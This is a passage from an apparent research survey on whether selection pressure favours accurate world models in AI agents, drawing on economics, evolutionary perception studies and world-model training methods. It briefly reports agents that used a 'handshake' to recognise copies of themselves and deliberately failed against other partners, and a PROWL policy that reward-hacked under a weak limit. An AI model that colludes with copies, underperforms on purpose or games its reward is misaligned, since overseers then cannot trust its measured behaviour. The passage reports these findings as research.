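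All the agents share one world model, which keeps learning as each new agent trains. An error in it therefore affects the whole population, and no agent can gain an advantage by having a better model. But because the agents deliberately behave differently, their pooled records should cover more situations than one agent's would, as Fudenberg and Lanzani's theory would predict. In the same way, buyers with varied tastes revealed the quality of objects that identical buyers never bought.

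Work on such populations also offers evidence on whether trained agents can recognise each other. Without such recognition, an agent with a wrong world model can't gain from its opponents' responses. Loo and colleagues report that earlier methods sometimes produced agents that used a "handshake", a pattern of moves, to identify their partner and then deliberately failed if the partner was not a copy of themselves. Trained agents can therefore learn to treat different partners differently, which makes the economists' results about games more plausible for AI agents, although nobody designed these experiments to test those results.

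No published experiment appears to have made correct and misspecified world models compete directly under selection. Wu and Zeevi come close, since their two kinds of seller compete for the same customers, but the proportions of the two kinds never change. Zhang and colleagues did apply selection to agents with learned world models, but all the agents used the same kind of network with the same inputs. A direct test would be fairly easy to run with the pricing simulation. Both kinds of seller would follow the same rule for experimenting with prices and be matched at random across many markets, and the more profitable kind would become more common. Running the simulation once with price experiments that fade and once with price experiments that continue would show whether the wrong model can persist when its users charge high prices together.

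## When selection does favour an accurate model

How long the sellers keep experimenting in the proposed pricing test could affect which model wins, and the test's designer decides that. Designers of training also decide how many tasks an agent faces, which data it learns from, and whether agents can recognise each other. Some of these choices give agents with accurate models an advantage, but none corrects every failure of selection.

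### More than one goal

The seller who is certain of an intercept of 28 and a slope of 5/2 picks the wrong price only when a unit costs between 0.8 and 1.5 to make. Suppose the cost varies evenly between 0 and 2 from season to season, and every seller knows it. This seller averages 32.1 per season, while one who knows the true line averages 36, so selection can act on the error.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a general result of this kind. Their agent acts in an environment with finitely many states. It can observe and reach all of them, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. The agent receives goals, each of which is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals or a choice between such sequences, such as "repair the machine in these steps, or find an engineer and report the fault". For every goal, its chance of success is at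 least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If *P* is the true probability that some action leads from one state to another, anyone who can see how the agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate *P̂* with

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If *P* is one half and the agent is perfect at goals with 51 steps, the estimate is within 0.1 of the truth. The estimate is equally accurate for an agent that succeeds only half as often as it could at goals with 101 steps. The agent's behaviour must therefore contain an accurate world model, even if no one trained it to predict anything.

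The proof relies on either-or choices. Suppose an agent will push a box 100 times and must commit at the start to either more than *k* successful pushes or at most *k*. A perfect agent picks the more likely goal. If it picks "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 69 and "at most *k*" from 70 onwards, the success rate must be between 0.69 and 0.71. With a δ of 0.2, an agent facing a true rate of 0.7 could choose either goal only when *k* is 69 or 70, so its choices would still reveal the rate fairly closely.

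Goals that the agent must reach in a single step reveal much less. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent's choices among such goals put no useful limit on any transition probability. The same action is the right choice whether the two options succeed 90 and 80 per cent of the time or 20 and 10 per cent. Longer goals also leave rare events uncertain. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, an estimate based on a perfect agent's choices for goals of 101 steps could still be wrong by 0.014, which is more than the probability itself.

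In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents did not meet the theorem's main condition because they failed completely at some goals of every length. The world models recovered from their choices were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The environment can also change while an agent's goal stays the same. Suppose a shopkeeper stocks umbrellas when the pavement is wet. This works until the city starts washing the streets. To adapt, the shopkeeper has to know that rain wets the pavement and that a wet pavement doesn't bring rain. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider agents that choose well after a large set of such changes. If an agent's average payoff stays within δ of the best possible after every change, its choices determine an approximate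 causal model, which describes what affects what and how strongly. The errors in the model's probabilities are zero when δ is zero, and grow in proportion to δ when it is small. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose nearly optimally after each change.

The result has a few exceptions. For example, an agent that maximises its average payoff can ignore a variable that changes the spread of an outcome but not the average payoff, so selection on average payoff will not disfavour agents that are wrong about that variable. Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision does not affect its environment, which excludes most of the problems of self-generated data.

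Both theorems describe agents that do well at every task in a wide range. Selection depends only on relative performance, so if all the agents do badly at most tasks, the least bad can survive with a poor model. Each agent's score also has to include its performance across the range. In the two-option problem, the correct learner earned more on average than the dogmatic agent only because the average included both success rates.

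Variety can restart learning that has stopped, but only if some goal makes the untried action look best. The seller who always charges 10 believes demand has an intercept of 7 and a slope of 1/2, so it would prefer that price at any unit cost. But if its goal in some seasons were to clear its stock, it would charge 2 and sell about 34 units instead of the 6 it expected. Variety does not address gains from commitment, since both theorems concern a single agent whose environment does not respond to the kind of agent it is.

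### The dispute over perception

Psychologists also disagree about whether evolution favours accurate perception. An animal that cannot tell two states of the world apart cannot form hypotheses that treat them differently, so its senses limit which world models it can learn.

In *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) simulated agents that compete for territories containing between 1 and 100 units of a resource. The payoff is highest at 50 units and falls on either side. One type of agent sees the exact quantity. Another sees each territory as one of three colours, ranked by quantity. A third also sees one of three colours, but ranked by payoff, so very small and very large quantities look the same to it. The simulation subtracts from each type's payoff for the information it uses.

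When gathering information did not reduce their payoff, the agents that saw exact quantities won. Agents that saw only three colours, based on payoff, won once gathering information reduced the exact perceivers' payoff by more than about 4.3 per cent, or 2.8 per cent when there were 30 territories to inspect instead of three. Agents whose three colours were based on quantity died out whenever agents with payoff-based colours were present.

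A later theorem, from *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, seems to go further. It compares two ways of using a signal. The "truth" strategy finds the most probable state of the world and acts as if that state were certain. The "fitness-only" strategy averages the payoff over all possible states. In the paper's example, three foods are worth 20, 4 and 3, and occur with probabilities 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. The food worth 4 gives off signal A three quarters of the time and signal B otherwise, and the other two do the reverse. The most likely food is the one worth 4 after A and the one worth 3 after B, so the truth strategy chooses the food signalling A and earns 5 on average. The fitness-only strategy chooses the food signalling B and earns 6.6 on average, because one in five B signals comes from the food worth 20.

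Prakash and colleagues conclude that the fitness-only strategy strictly dominates with a probability of at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of possible signals. With 11 signals, that is at least 80 per cent. They treat the two strategies' favourite signals as unrelated, although both depend on the same payoffs and probabilities. If each signal nearly identified one state, the strategies would almost always agree.

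A more basic problem is that both strategies use the same correct probabilities. The truth strategy loses because it ignores every state except the most likely one before it chooses. An agent with a correct world model that takes its perceived best reply would use the fitness-only strategy. The theorem is therefore good evidence against acting on a single best guess, but it gives no evidence that selection removes correct world models.

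Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020), in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, ask how often payoffs preserve the structure of the world, such as the order from less to more. Often they don't. Too much oxygen, for example, is fatal, and so is too little. If every assignment of payoffs to states is equally likely, the probability that payoffs preserve the order falls to zero as the numbers of states and payoff values grow. With five levels of a quantity and five possible payoffs, only 126 of the 3,125 assignments have payoffs that never fall as the quantity rises. But in most of the 3,125, payoffs jump up and down at random, and an animal would gain little from perceiving a quantity whose nearby values had unrelated payoffs.

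Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, point out that these simulations gave each agent only one goal. They imagine a frog that lays its eggs in moderately salty pools and finds food in fresh ones. Eyes that showed only whether a pool was good or bad for eggs would make fresh water look the same as very salty water, so the frog would have trouble finding food.

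In their own simulations, 1,000 agents saw 11 quantities of a resource in two colours. In each of 100 rounds, an agent knew the current payoffs, worked out which colour was better on average, and picked a resource of that colour. Agents then reproduced in proportion to their total payoff, with occasional random changes of colour. Berke and colleagues counted perception as accurate if each colour covered an unbroken range of quantities. They excluded payoffs that only rose or only fell, because these would have favoured accurate perception from the start. After 1,500 generations, accurate perception was the most common kind in the following shares of runs:

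| Number of different payoff functions | Runs in which accurate perception dominated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

Two goals were enough for accurate perception to dominate if they differed sharply. It dominated in every run when the two payoff functions overlapped by only about 10 per cent, and in 10 per cent of runs when they were nearly identical. Payoffs that overlap so little usually have their peaks far apart, so a single boundary between "less" and "more" serves both goals. The accurate perception was also fairly crude, since with 2,000 payoff functions most agents just divided the 11 quantities into one group of five and one of six.

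The result depends on perception staying the same when the goal changes. If the frog's eyes could adjust to each goal, it could see the world in several differently distorted ways and still do well at every goal. Berke and colleagues argue that human vision mostly can't adjust like this, but acknowledge that the point is controversial. For AI agents, whether perception adjusts to the goal is partly a design choice. By the same reasoning, selection pushes a world model shared by many tasks towards accuracy, while a separate model for each task can keep any errors that don't hurt performance on that task.

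### Data the agent would not choose

A more direct way to restart learning is to make agents try actions they think are bad. Suppose a rule forces every seller to charge its less preferred price in one season out of twenty. A seller who considers every straight line possible but is stuck charging 10 would discover the true line in its first forced season, and would then earn an average of 65.6 a season. A dogmatic seller who is certain of an intercept of 7 and a slope of 1/2 would learn nothing and average 22.4. Without the rule, both could go on earning 20 forever. Forced variation would also correct the advertisers who settled on a wrong slope, because the precision of their estimates would keep growing.

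An informed seller would earn 68 per season if it stopped experimenting, which is 2.4 more than it earns by following the rule. Selection therefore favours sellers who learn the truth and then stop experimenting. If population-based training can adjust how much its agents explore, it may reduce exploration for the same reason it reduced learning rates too early.

Broader data help less when the world model excludes the truth. The workers who overshot had allowed for a rising tax rate, but all their records came from workers with an effort of 5. If a third of the population were assigned to each of the three efforts and the results were pooled, these workers would overestimate the extra tax from raising their effort from 3 to 4 by 0.07 instead of 0.11. They would still expect slightly more from an effort of 3 (2.56) than from the best effort of 4 (2.54), so they would choose 3 and earn less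 than the residents. The evidence from varied tastes led the reluctant buyers to choose correctly only because their new model could represent what it showed.

Data from other agents can also be used to test a model. Such a test would have exposed the worst robots in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, which predicted little except their own falls. But the test should score decisions as well as predictions, because the less profitable belief can fit even balanced records better. If half the sales records come from each price, the belief in intercepts from 28 to 32 and slopes from 3/2 to 5/2 still fits them better than the dogmatic belief in an intercept of 28 and a slope of 5/2 (an average divergence of 18.5 against 30.5), yet the seller who holds it charges the wrong price.

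For agents with learned world models, developers can choose training environments where the model is weak. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, introduced a method called WAKER for agents that explore before they know their tasks. They show that an agent that plans perfectly inside its world model has

$$\text{regret}\le\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat T,T)\big]$$

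Regret is the payoff the agent loses by not having the best policy, γ is the discount factor, and TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the learned dynamics *T̂* and the true dynamics *T* give to the same event. The average is over situations reached by an exploration policy that looks for the largest errors. Reducing the worst error across environments therefore limits the regret on any later task. When γ is 0.99, however, the bound multiplies the average error by 39,600, while total reward cannot exceed 100. The bound is then informative only if the average error is below about 0.25 per cent, so it supports the choice of method more than it guarantees good performance.

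WAKER trains several networks and uses their disagreement to estimate the error, because it cannot measure the true error. It picks environments at random one time in five and otherwise picks those where the networks disagree most. Rigter and colleagues tested the agents on 100 random environments and averaged the ten worst results. On a task of sorting blocks, WAKER scored 0.71, random selection of training environments scored 0.40, and always training in the most complex environment scored 0.24. For a robot walking on rough ground, WAKER scored 818 and random selection scored 749. Agents also needed to explore within their environments, since those that moved at random scored almost zero on sorting whether WAKER or random selection chose the environments.

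*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) uses nearly the same rule for choosing environments. The rule's weakness is that the networks can agree and all be wrong, for example when their inputs don't show whether the floor is wet. The regret bound doesn't cover this case because it assumes the model can encode everything relevant in what the agent has seen.

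An agent that looks for large errors has the opposite problem. It could keep returning to a random outcome, such as a coin toss, that it will never learn to predict. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) addresses this by using a second network to estimate how much of the error further training could remove, and rewarding the agent only for that part. In a small grid world with random outcomes, this produced a more accurate world model than rewarding the whole error or rewarding visits to rarely seen places.

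*PROWL* (2026) trains a policy to find sequences of actions in Minecraft that a video world model predicts badly, and then trains the model on them. A limit keeps the policy close to normal behaviour. When this limit was weak, the policy raised its score in ways the designers had not intended (reward hacking). With a suitable limit, the world model became more robust on unfamiliar sequences than one trained only on recorded play. However, the limit may also leave errors far from normal behaviour undiscovered.

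### Opponents that look for weaknesses

In games, developers can train opponents to find the situations where an agent is wrong. DeepMind used this method in 2019 for AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Its training league included opponents called exploiters, some of which only had to beat the current main agents. The main agents then trained against the exploiters and learned to correct the weaknesses those opponents had exposed.

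Exploiters address errors that all the agents in a population share, such as the Go programs' misjudgement of rings. These errors put no agent at a disadvantage as long as the agents play only each other. An exploiter can beat agents that make the error, so selection can act on it. But an exploiter finds only the weaknesses it can learn to use, and, as with the Go programs, correcting those errors may not teach the agents the general rule.

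StarCraft and Go are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A player with a wrong model cannot gain from commitment against well-informed opponents in such a game, because an opponent's best reply is also the reply that hurts the player most. In the duopoly, an exploiter that maximised its own profit would cut its output to 3 when it met a seller committed to 6, which would reward the mistake. An exploiter that tried only to hurt its rivals could flood the market until the price fell to zero, but then a seller with a correct model would earn nothing either. Exploiters are therefore a poor way to remove wrong models from markets when commitment makes those models profitable.

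### Hidden identities

He and Libgober's result about unrecognised entrants implies that a wrong model cannot invade a correct population in the duopoly if sellers cannot tell whom they face. Hiding identities can also bring back a correct model that has already disappeared.

When all sellers were certain that the slope was 0.5, they earned 11.52 each, and a correct newcomer whom they recognised earned only 10.24. If the sellers can't recognise the newcomer, they keep producing 4.8 each, as they do against each other. The newcomer's best reply is to produce 3.6, which gives a price of 3.6 and earnings of 12.96. As the correct model spreads, sellers who hold it earn 12.5 per cent more than mistaken ones, whatever the share of each. Under the replicator dynamic, the correct model grows from 1 per cent of the population to a majority in about 40 generations, and average earnings eventually return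 to 16.

This remedy is hard to maintain if an opponent's moves reveal what a label would, as with the "handshake" that some of the cooking agents used. The guarantee also holds only if the rules of the game stay the same. Hiding identities does not help a seller that has stopped learning, or one whose corrected model overshoots.

Selection can also remove errors that help everyone. In the investment game, agents with the wrong model invested 2 with each other and 1 with correct agents, which protected them once they were common. If they couldn't tell the two groups apart, a correct newcomer could invest 1 with everyone and earn 3 while the others earned 2.5. Selection would then spread the correct model, and average earnings would fall from 2.5 to 2.
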